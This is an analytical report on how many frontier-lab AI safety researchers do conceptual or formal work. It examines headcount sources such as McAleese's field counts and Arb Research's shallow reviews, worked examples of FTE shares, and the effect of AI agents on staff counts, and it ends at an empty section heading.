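# How much frontier-lab safety staff does conceptual or formal work: the estimates and their reliability

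## What is being counted, and why the definition decides the answer

Technical AI safety is research that aims to make AI systems safe by technical means rather than through policy or advocacy. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many of the safety researchers there run experiments on models. Others write arguments and plans, and some prove theorems. People have counted researchers per organisation, researchers per line of work, papers, and names on team pages, but no published count directly measures what share of the labs' safety researchers does each kind of work.

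The question matters most to people deciding what to fund or what career to pursue. An extra researcher usually does more good in work that few others do, so a funder considering a grant to a group of mathematicians wants to know how many people already do such work and whether the labs will do it anyway. An outside group of five adds little if the labs already employ thirty theorists, but more than triples the number of people working on the problem if they employ only two.

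For that decision, the absolute number matters at least as much as the share, because 5% of a staff of 400 is twenty people, while 20% of 40 is eight. The share is better evidence of a lab's priorities and of what it would do with its next hundred hires. But a low share could mean either that the lab's managers think little of theory or that they leave it to universities and nonprofits. Proofs don't require access to unreleased models, so managers may keep their own staff for experiments that nobody outside the lab could run.

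### Conceptual, formal and empirical work

Conceptual work is research whose main product is an argument, a definition, a proposed approach or a threat model (an account of how an AI system could come to do harm). One example is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.) The paper sets out a plan whose merit depends on its reasoning. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists it as Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda.

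Formal work has a mathematical model, a theorem or a proof as its main product. In one line of this work, called asymptotic guarantees, a researcher models a process for training or supervising an AI system mathematically, then tries to prove that with enough good human data, training time and network capacity the system will, in the limit, meet a given specification. One such process is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. A researcher can prove that the honest side wins under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't establish that a real model, trained with finite resources, meets those conditions.

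Empirical work ends with researchers experimenting on, measuring or changing an actual AI system. For example, in a 2025 pilot, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models. The findings concerned how those particular models behaved, which nobody could have learned by reasoning alone.

These definitions classify work by a project's main product, not by what a person is doing at a given hour. All researchers spend time thinking, and an interpretability researcher, who studies the internal computations of trained models, may spend a week at a whiteboard before running anything. That week still counts as empirical work because it is preparation for an experiment.

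Many projects are still hard to classify. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Arb Research's review lists the paper under debate, asymptotic guarantees, and methods that use existing models to align later ones. Only the entry for asymptotic guarantees is in the section titled "Theory", so someone counting theorists by heading would include or omit Buhl and her co-authors depending on which entry they read first. Conceptual and formal work are even harder to separate, and the review's four-way classification of research approaches has a single tag for mathematics and philosophy. That is a practical reason to count the two together and compare the total with empirical work.

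### The lab theory share and the field theory share

Some researchers work part-time, and some give only part of their week to safety. Careful counts therefore use full-time equivalents, or FTEs. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one. The lab theory share is then

$$\text{lab theory share} = \frac{\sum_i f_i \, t_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where the sums run over all the technical safety staff at frontier labs, $f_i$ is the FTE that person $i$ puts into safety, and $t_i$ is the fraction of that time which goes to conceptual or formal work. A half-time researcher who spends 40% of her hours on theory has $f = 0.5$ and $t = 0.4$. She adds 0.2 to the top of the fraction and 0.5 to the bottom.

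Outsiders can make a reasonable estimate of the denominator from team pages and LinkedIn, but $t_i$ is much harder to estimate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed that AI companies log how their researchers divide their time, using software that sorts on-screen activity into categories. Such logs would come closest to a record of $t_i$, but they would measure theoretical work poorly. The proposed categories group "formulating hypotheses" with designing experiments and include none for proofs. The software would also miss thinking done away from the office, a gap that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Such thinking is a small part of an experimenter's work but could be half of a mathematician's.

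Most of the existing evidence concerns another ratio, the field theory share. The formula is the same, but the sums run over the whole technical AI safety field: university groups, nonprofits, government institutes and independent researchers as well as the labs. If the labs employ a fraction $w$ of the field's FTEs, then

$$\text{field share} = w \times \text{lab share} + (1 - w) \times \text{outside share}$$

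We can infer little about the lab share from the field share alone. Suppose the field share is 20% and the labs employ half the field. The lab share could then be anywhere from zero, if 40% of the work outside the labs is theory, to 40%, if none of it is. Hardly any of the people whom Arb Research names in its theory entries also appear in its entries for the labs, which suggests that the field share is higher than the lab share. This evidence is weak, because both sets of names are samples.

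### An invented team of forty

An imaginary lab safety team has 40 full-time members. Two prove theorems, and four write threat models and research plans. Ten mostly run experiments but spend a fifth of their time on theory. The other 24 only run experiments.

Counting only proof work gives 2 out of 40, or 5%. Adding the four full-time conceptual staff raises this to 6 out of 40, or 15%. The ten part-time theorists add 10 × 0.2 = 2 FTEs, for a total of 8 out of 40, or 20%. Only the 20% figure follows the full formula, but outsiders are least likely to reach it because the ten look like experimenters on a team page.

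The shares also depend on who counts as safety staff. Some lab employees work on the safety of current products: they train models to refuse dangerous requests, harden them against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) and ban abusive accounts. If this lab has 80 such people and none of them does theory, including them raises the safety staff from 40 to 120 and cuts every share to a third of what it was.

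| What counts as theory | Theory FTEs | Share of 40 | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs only | 2 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Proofs and full-time conceptual work | 6 | 15% | 5% |
| The same, plus part-time theory | 8 | 20% | 6.7% |

The same staff can yield anything from 1.7% to 20%, a twelvefold range, depending on the definitions used. The figure of 5% appears twice, once for proofs in the small team and once for all full-time theory in the large one, so two matching estimates can describe different things. If a survey counted everyone who ever does theoretical work, the share would be higher still, at 40% (16 of 40 people), because each part-timer would count as a whole person. Small headcounts also make the shares volatile. If one of the two mathematicians resigned, the proofs-only share of the small team would nearly halve, from 5% to 2.6%.

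Real labs have this same denominator problem. Google DeepMind gives the size of its safety team as a range. In Arb Research's list, its safety teams include interpretability, amplified oversight (the company's name for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check), and a mitigations team that handles refusal training, jailbreaks and account bans. Anthropic's teams range from interpretability to trust and safety. Meta's entry describes safety as "integrated into" capabilities research, which leaves no clear team to count as the denominator.

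The theory share depends most on whether safety staff includes people who work on post-training, the stage at which a lab shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from bulk data. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", work on what it calls iterative alignment, the practice of nudging models towards wanted behaviour by optimising their output. The qualifier is fair because the same work makes a model both safer and a product people will pay for, and no rule settles how much of it to count as safety. If the labs had 200 other technical safety staff, 20 of them theorists, theorists would make up 10% of the total with post-training staff excluded and under 3% with 500 of them included.

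It therefore helps to read a count's stated scope before its total. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended effects on the world. This definition excludes misuse, policy, general capability tests and most product security, so it would remove many of the 80 product staff in the example, but it includes iterative alignment.

### Headcount when AI agents do part of the work

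Arb Research estimates that the safety team makes up under 5% of all staff at each of five companies, and adds, "Not counting the AIs". This exclusion could seem minor at the end of 2025, but within a year it had become a real difficulty for anyone who measures research effort in people.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, gives the clearest figures. It covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and where its computing power goes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from high-level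 instructions while a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, described the step from collaborating to leading as a move towards more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Such decisions are close to conceptual work.

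Anthropic built the index from roughly 15,000 model-development tasks, drawn from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels, so a model graded its own contribution. The 26% also covers all AI research and development, so it cannot be used as a figure for safety research.

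Evidence closer to safety comes from an April 2026 Anthropic experiment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had worked on it for a week. A headcount would have included the two researchers but not the agents.

AI agents can make the theory share overstate or understate changes in the amount of theory done. In the earlier example of a team of 40, suppose agents take over half the experimental work and the lab then moves 12 of the 24 pure experimenters to other jobs. The team shrinks to 28 while theory still takes up 8 FTEs, so the share rises from 20% to 29% although nobody does more theory than before. If agents help with proofs instead, the two mathematicians may produce as many results as ten once did, but the share stays the same.

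Automation may not reduce staff numbers. Chan and colleagues recommend that labs report researcher headcount for each team, excluding product and business staff, but they warn that headcount could stay high or even rise while AI does more of the work. As long as some tasks still need a person, such as setting the overall direction of research, those tasks limit how fast the rest can proceed, and the people who can do them become more valuable.

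According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not translate into its share of effort. The mismatch must be worse for theoretical work, since developing a threat model takes hardly any computing power.

People still do much of the research, though. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers rather than working alone. METR is an outside evaluator and had unusual access to the company, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence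 that METR found most informative.

Leaving AI agents out of the count is a fairly minor problem for estimates that stop at the end of 2025, because Claude still led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026. A headcount from the second half of 2026 needs to list agents separately, and no lab has yet shown how to convert their work into full-time equivalents.

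## Headcounts by organisation

The simplest way to measure the field is to list the organisations that do safety research, guess how many people each one employs for it, and add up the guesses. The early totals were rough. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the number of safety researchers at about 30 in 2017, and a Vox article gave about 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020. Todd's figure for 2022 was 100, based on about ten groups with about ten researchers each. That estimate is good enough to show that the field was tiny, but it doesn't show how many of the 100 worked at a lab or how many of those did theory.

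### The State of AI Report

In the 2021 edition of *State of AI Report*, their annual slide deck on the AI industry, the investors Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich found fewer than 100 researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match people's, at seven leading organisations. The seven included academic groups as well as companies, so the figure is not a count of lab staff alone. Anthropic (42%) and "HCAI" (36%) had the largest shares of their headcount working on alignment. "HCAI" is probably the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university centre at Berkeley.

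The count was also limited to long-term alignment, according to a note under the chart, and left out safety work on nearer-term problems. The deck's executive summary says that the major AI labs alone had fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers. Hogarth and Benaich give their own "primary research" as the only source, so nobody else can check whom they included.

A year later, the launch page for *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) put the number of safety researchers at large AI labs at an estimated 300, compared with under 100 in the previous report. The slide in the deck itself (*State of AI Report*, 2022) gives 300 as the number of researchers working full-time on AI safety. It doesn't mention labs, and the text beside the number is about new nonprofits, a popular online course and a PhD fellowship. Benaich and Hogarth now caption the same slide "A small field attracts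 more people". The 300 is therefore almost certainly a total for the whole field, which the launch page mislabelled.

The tripling is therefore mostly due to a difference in scope. The 2021 number covers long-term alignment at seven organisations, while the 2022 number covers AI safety everywhere, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the labs' growth rate.

### McAleese's count of 2022

Stephen McAleese published a much more careful estimate in 2022 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that many safety researchers read. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes topics such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted research engineers and analysts as researchers, along with scientists. His technical research category included both machine learning and conceptual work such as threat modelling, but his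 table doesn't show how many lab employees did each.

McAleese used four kinds of source, which he ranked from most to least reliable:

1. web pages on which an organisation lists its researchers
2. people who work at the organisation
3. authors of papers and posts
4. LinkedIn's figures for employee numbers

For DeepMind, the third method involved collecting the publications that the company had tagged as safety and counting their distinct authors. OpenAI's publications had no such tag, so McAleese decided by hand which ones were about safety. Counting authors includes people who helped with one paper and then went back to other work, and it misses safety staff who haven't published. These errors have opposite effects on the count, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

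He gave each organisation a best guess, a 95% interval and a confidence rating.

| Organisation | Estimate | 95% interval | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low |
| The three labs together | 55 | 15–150 | |
| Whole technical field | 277 | 99–558 | Medium |

McAleese got the interval for the field by adding up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds, and the row for the three labs does the same. If the three labs' errors were independent, the interval would narrow to roughly 32–111, because the true figures would be unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. But the errors probably aren't independent. If McAleese defined "safety researcher" more strictly than the labs did, he would have undercounted all three.

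Either interval is too wide to estimate the share of safety staff who do theory. Even if we knew that the three labs employed exactly five theorists in 2022, those five would be 9% of 55 staff, a third of 15, or 3% of 150.

Staff were hard to count even at organisations with public staff pages. McAleese first put CHAI at 30 people. A LessWrong commenter checked the website and found perhaps six people doing recognisable alignment research. McAleese checked it too, found 40 people, mostly graduate students and interns, and settled on 25. Both were reading the same list of names, so they disagreed about who counts as a researcher and what counts as alignment research. Nobody seems to have settled the lab figures with a comparable list, which is presumably why Anthropic's has the lowest confidence rating.

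### Why 55 and 300 can both be right

McAleese's estimate of 55 people at three labs and the estimate of 300 "at large AI labs" are from the same year, but the second is more than five times the first. Adding more labs would not close the gap. McAleese dropped Google Brain and Meta from an early version because he knew too little about them, but the commenter who asked about them would have been pleased to learn of even five alignment researchers at Meta. The top of McAleese's summed interval for the three labs is 150, half of the larger estimate.

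The gap disappears once the 300 is read as a field total. McAleese's 277 rounds to 300, and 80,000 Hours was also using 300 at the time for everyone working on existential risk from AI. The 80,000 Hours estimate was based on the public database AI Watch and had a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, January 2023) raised it to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, or again about 300. These estimates all describe the field, though they are not fully independent, since McAleese listed the 80,000 Hours figure among earlier estimates.

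The lab figures are fairly consistent. Hogarth and Benaich put the number of safety staff at the major labs at fewer than 50 in 2021, and McAleese put it at 55 across three labs in 2022. Both figures could be too low for the same reasons.

A smaller discrepancy concerns OpenAI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* puts the company's scalable alignment team at about 7 people, while McAleese estimates 20 for OpenAI as a whole. The figures could both be right, since the team could be part of the larger group, and McAleese later guessed that it had once had 5 to 10 members. But using 7 instead of 20 would nearly triple the estimated share of staff who do theory, from 5% to 14% if there were one theorist.

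### The 2025 count

Three years later, McAleese (2025) repeated the exercise with a much longer list of organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He found them through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work before making what he calls "an intuitive guess". The new table has no intervals or confidence ratings, so it looks more precise than the old one but is not.

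The total for active organisations is 604 FTEs. The first version of the post gave 620. It listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese told a commenter that the second row was a mistake, not a count of volunteers. The corrected table has a single row of 30 for Apart. The table's rows now add up to 629, and removing the 25 people at three groups that closed in 2024 leaves 604, although the printed total is still the old 645.

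| Lab | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 | Miscellaneous technical research |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 | LLM safety |
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 | Interpretability |
| Meta | not listed | 5 | LLM safety |
| Total | 55 | 90 | |
| Share of the technical field | 20% | 15% | |

On these figures, the labs' share of the field shrank while the companies grew several times over, and OpenAI lost a quarter of its safety researchers. The OpenAI loss may well be real, but a fall from 20 to 15 is far too small to be evidence of it when the first figure had an interval of 5 to 50.

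The last column is a problem for estimating theory work because McAleese gave each organisation only one category and counted all its staff under it. His graphs treat all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers and all 15 at OpenAI as working on LLM safety. Google DeepMind's 30 fall under a miscellaneous category that he describes as mostly empirical, even though they include Shah and his colleagues, who wrote the company's long conceptual plan for AGI safety. The labs' theory share in this dataset is therefore zero, and would be zero even if half of Anthropic's safety staff worked full time on proofs.

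The rule distorts the other categories too. Anthropic supplies 40 of the 122 FTEs under interpretability, so that total is too high by however many of those 40 do something else. Outside the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute is counted as 50 people doing "evals", meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave. But Buhl and her co-authors, whose safety case for debate was hard to classify, worked there.

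McAleese wrote the post to find out how fast the field was growing, and one label per organisation is a reasonable shortcut for that purpose.

### What the table implies about theory in the field

Giving each organisation a single label is less misleading for small groups where everyone does similar work, so the table can give a rough figure for theory outside the labs. Four active groups have a plainly theoretical category. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), with 4 people, is listed under "theoretical AI safety research". CORAL (2 people), Dovetail Research (5) and Orthogonal (1) are listed under agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agency, goals and optimisation are. Together, the four groups have 12 of the 604 people counted, or 2%.

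The 2022 table had no categories, but the later table lists two of the same organisations under theoretical ones. In 2022, ARC had 2 people and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit devoted to agent foundations, had 10. Applying the later categories to the 2022 figures gives 12 theorists out of 277 people, or 4%. The share of theorists in the field therefore seems to have halved between the two tables, while their number stayed level.

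The halving is less certain than it looks, because nobody has sorted 80 of the people in the 2022 count by type of work. McAleese put them in a row called "Other", which was larger than the three labs combined. He built it from a list of people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, and who didn't work at any organisation in the table. They included independent researchers such as John Wentworth, participants in training programmes, and students. If a quarter of them were theorists, theorists' share of the field in 2022 was 32 of 277, or 12%. If half were, it was 19%.

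Some evidence suggests the true figure was well above 4%. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that there are 300 alignment researchers and complains that many of them do "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. At 4%, that would be only 12 people, which is hardly "many". The essay is a polemic for more work on scalable alignment, so its author had a motive to exaggerate, but he would have had to exaggerate a great deal for 4% to be correct.

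The 2025 figure also depends on which labels count as theoretical. Including a programme on "provably safe AI" and one independent researcher on "brain-like AGI safety" brings the number of theorists to 14. Adding the 10 people in two "interdisciplinary" groups brings it to 24 of 604, or 4%. The new table has no "Other" row, so it no longer includes most independent researchers, who may be more theoretical than average.

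The number of theorists may not have stayed level. CORAL dates from 2017 and Dovetail from 2022, but neither had its own row in the 2022 table. If McAleese had listed them then at their 2025 sizes, the 2022 count would have been 19 instead of 12. The main loss since then came from a change of strategy at one nonprofit, MIRI, which removed its 10 technical researchers from the active total in 2024. They were about half of the theorists identifiable from the table. MIRI now appears in McAleese's table of non-technical organisations, with 5 people doing advocacy.

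The newer organisations provide better evidence of a falling share, because that evidence relies on only one table. Groups that started in 2023 or later have 243 FTEs in the 2025 data. The largest are the AI Security Institute with 50, METR with 31, the interpretability company Goodfire with 29 and the testing organisation Apollo Research with 19. Only one of the 243, at Orthogonal, works at a group with an agent foundations or theoretical label. Each group has only one label, so this count may miss theorists at groups with other labels, but even with another twenty, fewer than one in ten people at these groups would do theory.

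The four labs employ 90 of the 604 FTEs, so the weight $w$ in the earlier formula is about 0.15. The dataset records no theorists at the labs, and the 12 it identifies elsewhere are 2.3% of the remaining 514 people. If 10% of the lab staff did theory, that would add 9 people and raise the field share from 2% to 3.5%. At 13%, the labs would have as many theorists as ARC, CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal combined. The dataset therefore can't detect a modest theory share at the labs, even though it would matter a lot to a funder relying on headcounts.

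### The reconstructed years

For each of his two posts, McAleese had staff numbers for only one year. He used a formula to fill in the other years in his graphs, which run back to the early days of the field, so the graphs are not reliable evidence of a trend since 2018.

In the 2022 model, each organisation's headcount starts at zero in its founding year and grows linearly to its current size. The simpler 2025 model uses an organisation's current headcount for every year since its founding, as McAleese confirmed in replies to comments. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 safety researchers today, so the model also counts 30 in 2010.

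Running the second formula on the published table shows how far it departs from other estimates.

| Year | Separate estimate for the field | Field in the 2025 model | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | 110 | 45 |
| 2020 | about 50 | 154 | 45 |
| 2022 | 277 | 386 | 85 |
| 2025 | | 604 | 85 |

For 2017, the model's figure for safety researchers at two labs is higher than Todd's figure for the whole world. The lab total then stays the same until 2021, when Anthropic is founded and all 40 of its present researchers are added at once, and it doesn't change after that. Because the lab column changes only when a company is founded, it can't reflect hiring, departures or reorganisations at the labs.

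One reader who had been around in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI, against about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that the model's estimate was too high and suggested going back to linear growth, but pointed out that this would misrepresent organisations that grow quickly and then level off. The 2022 model, which used linear growth, gave DeepMind and OpenAI a combined total of about 13 safety researchers in 2017, compared with 45 in the newer model. Much of that difference comes from the choice of formula.

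The choice also affects growth rates. McAleese's fitted curve for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year. Between his two direct estimates, 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025, the field grew by about 30% a year, but part of that growth comes from a longer list of organisations. Using the model's value for 2022 instead lowers the rate since then to 16%. McAleese also measures the error of his 2022 curve, which predicted 484 people for 2025, against a "true value" of 604, but that figure is itself a sum of his guesses.

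A history of the theory share based on these graphs would have the same flaws. The share would drop whenever a new empirical organisation opened and when MIRI closed its technical programme, and would otherwise drift for reasons unrelated to what researchers were doing.

### Who is missing

The most basic objection came from a researcher at CHAI, who commented that the 2025 post really counts the people at AI safety organisations. He wrote that plenty of safety research happens in university groups that don't use the label, and that some of their members work on little else. He also thought that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the main point. He said his count would leave out, for example, a language-model researcher who divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

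The same commenter called the figure for his own centre, CHAI, a major undercount. McAleese put it at 10 technical FTEs, down from 25 in 2022, which is a little over half the commenter's estimate of 18. No insider at any other technical organisation supplied a number. The non-technical table seems to overcount the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which it lists at 25 FTEs, because an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The CHAI error may not apply to every row, but outsiders can see less of a frontier lab than of a Berkeley research centre, so the estimates for labs may be no more reliable.

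Another commenter noted that McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in his 2022 post to more than 100 in his 2025 post. To the commenter, this suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been working on safety for years and that, if the pattern held, the current total was probably also too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese attributed the increase to a longer list and a new formula that raised the estimates for all the early years. The formula change removes much of the evidence from 2016, since it would have raised that year's estimate even without any new names.

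The first explanation, though, supports the commenter. Seventeen groups in the 2025 table already existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's table of technical or non-technical organisations, among them the Stanford Center for AI Safety and David Bau's interpretability group. At their 2025 sizes they have 136 FTEs, or 49% of the 277 that McAleese found in 2022. The real omission was smaller, because some of their members may have been counted under "Other" and some groups have surely grown. An undercount of a quarter or a third in 2022 seems plausible, and nothing suggests that the 2025 search was complete.

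Differences in definition can change the total much more than omissions do. McAleese's technical and non-technical counts for 2025 add up to about 1,100 people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a figure of a few thousand people working on the most important challenges from AI, which include misuse of AI to seize power as well as loss of control. Arb Research's 500 or more FTEs on iterative alignment would alone almost equal McAleese's technical total, so he can have included little of the labs' post-training work.

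Readers also questioned the estimates for the labs. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so small and asked how McAleese had reached them. McAleese answered that he had estimated how many people the companies' research agendas and publications would require. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and knew of "a few" at each company. He conceded that he might be underestimating labs that had grown so fast, and that many more employees could be working on safety some of the time.

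If the labs were undercounted by the 50 to 100% that the commenter proposed for the field, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had about 130 to 170 safety researchers in 2025 instead of 85. The effect on the theory share depends on who is missing. A count that starts from published agendas should include anyone whose work appears in them, including the people who write conceptual plans. It is more likely to miss engineers who build tests and training systems, and adding them would lower the share. The rule about full-time teams also excludes part-time theorists, and adding them would raise the share. For example, a researcher on a product team who spends one day a week on a safety proof counts as 0.2 FTE in both the numerator and the denominator of the lab theory share, but is left out of McAleese's table.

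## Headcounts by research agenda

McAleese gave each organisation a single category, so his data can't show a theorist at a company he labelled empirical. A count by research agenda (a line of work with shared aims and methods) could, because it can divide a company's staff among several agendas. The main source of such counts is a series of "shallow reviews" published every year since 2023, of which Arb Research's 2025 survey is the third.

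Gavin Leech, in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He did not look for relevant work by ordinary labs and academics who don't present it as alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* noted that parts of the field had become mainstream, which made it hard to find researchers who don't post on LessWrong. Both reviews therefore probably covered independent theorists better than company staff. They also missed some forum regulars. Steven Byrnes, who works on the brain circuitry behind social instincts and its implications for AI, was added to the 2024 review only after he commented on it.

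### How an agenda gets a headcount

Arb Research uses "agenda" as an abstract label for work that spans several papers and organisations. The people in an agenda may share methods or aims, or may just work with the same leader. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as Anthropic's work on circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out particular computations. But iterative alignment is enormous and has no leader, and many contributors may not know they belong to it.

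For the 2025 edition, the reviewers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, along with everything by about 120 known safety researchers. They added all posts on the Alignment Forum and all LessWrong posts about AI. A language model filtered the links and suggested an agenda for each, and the reviewers then went through the results by hand. The review includes about 700 of the more than 2,000 links. The reviewers drafted the list of roughly 70 agendas themselves, starting from the previous year's list. They then tried having AI update the list to fit the papers, but the results were poor. They spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects.

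*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, describes in some detail how the reviewers searched for and sorted papers and posts. Those steps don't count people, and the page doesn't explain how the reviewers estimated FTEs. The figures look like order-of-magnitude estimates. Six of the eight in the section on theory are "1-10", and ranges such as 10–50 and 10–100 recur elsewhere. The reviewers asked 50 safety researchers to look over the parts they knew best, so somebody would probably have noticed a figure that was wrong by a factor of ten, but an expert would have little reason to object to a range as wide as 1–10.

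People can also appear under several agendas because many researchers work on more than one, which makes the headcounts hard to add up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appears in five entries on interpretability. Two of them, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs, so adding them would presumably count one group twice. The ten include Dario Amodei, who wrote an essay on interpretability but works full-time as Anthropic's chief executive.

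### The section on theory

Arb Research places each agenda in a section and also tags many of them with an approach, using a scheme from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Engineering means adjusting a model's outputs until they improve. Behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms that connect them. The fourth approach, mathematics and philosophy, provides concepts for the other three. The scheme also sorts agendas into three levels by how difficult they assume alignment will be. Arb Research calls it Ngo's "3x3" despite the four approaches, so the tag for mathematics and philosophy may be a later addition.

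The tag is a poor guide to who does theory. Research on tiling agents, which concerns how an AI system could modify itself without losing its goals, is among the most theoretical work in the field, but Arb Research tags it as "cognitivist science". The definition also treats mathematics and philosophy as support for other approaches, so a lab researcher who supplies concepts to a team of experimenters will tend to be counted under the experimenters' tag.

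The section headed "Theory" is easier to count. It has nine entries, eight of them with an FTE estimate.

| Agenda | Subject | Estimated FTEs | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What agency, goals and optimisation are | none given | 8 |
| Tiling agents | Self-modification that preserves goals | 1–10 | 1 |
| High-actuation spaces | Inferring an AI's goals whatever hardware it runs on | 1–10 | 8 |
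| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works in the limit | 5–10 | 8 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of what a network computes | 1–10 | 5 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Formal predictions about powerful AI systems | 1–10 | 6 |
| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to AI that accepts correction | 1–10 | 1 |
| Natural abstractions | How concepts form and translate between minds | 1–10 | 5 |
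| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 14–73 | 45 |

The 45 names belong to 41 people, since John Wentworth, David Lorell, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat each appear twice. Removing duplicates barely changes the FTE total, because at most Wentworth and Lorell are counted twice in it. Demski and Eisenstat each have one of their two listings under agent foundations, which has no FTE figure and so adds nothing to the total. That missing figure matters more than the duplicates. If the eight people named under agent foundations worked on it full-time, and the other estimates already included Demski and Eisenstat, the total would rise by six, to 20–79.

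The range is wide mostly because of the 1–10 entries, which also make the total depend on how finely the reviewers divided the subject. They split corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction or shutdown, into two entries, which together add 2–20 to the total. A single entry for the same people might well have added 1–10. Summing the geometric means of the ranges, about 3 for an entry of 1–10, gives a reasonable central estimate of 29 FTEs.

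That is more than twice the 12 theorists identifiable in McAleese's table for 2025. The two counts are close where they cover the same group. McAleese counts 2 people at CORAL, which pursues the learning-theoretic agenda, and Arb Research estimates 3. Much of the difference comes from people whom a count by organisation puts in another category or leaves out. Most of those named under asymptotic guarantees work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and McAleese put all of its staff under evaluations. Wentworth and Lorell work outside the organisations he listed.

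Iterative alignment has 500 or more FTEs, "in some sense", compared with 14–73 theorists, which is between 7 and 36 people on post-training for every theorist. Post-training is also product work, so this ratio is weak evidence of how safety researchers choose their subjects.

A better denominator is the sum of the review's FTE estimates, which is roughly 1,100 to 2,900 without iterative alignment, counting "100+" as 100. Theory is 1.2% of that total at the low end of all the ranges and 2.5% at the high end. Including 500 people for iterative alignment lowers these shares to 0.9% and 2.2%. But the totals are surely inflated. The interpretability entries alone add up to at least 384 FTEs, while McAleese found 122, and repeated listings like Nanda's must account for some of the gap. Dividing the theory estimates by McAleese's 604 researchers instead gives 2% to 12%, with 5% for the central figure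 of 29. That 5% is only a rough estimate of theory's share of the field, because the two sources have different scopes.

The total for theory also depends on which agendas count as theory. Arb Research lists game theory for groups of AI systems (10 FTEs) under multi-agent work. It lists guaranteed-safe AI (10–100), which aims at systems whose outputs provably meet a formal specification, under "Safety by construction". The study of how structure develops during training (10–50), which draws on a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory, is under interpretability. Moving all three into theory would raise the total to 44–233. The true increase would be smaller because many of those people write software or run experiments, but the upper estimate for guaranteed-safe AI alone exceeds the upper estimate for the whole theory section.

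### Lab researchers who do theory under other headings

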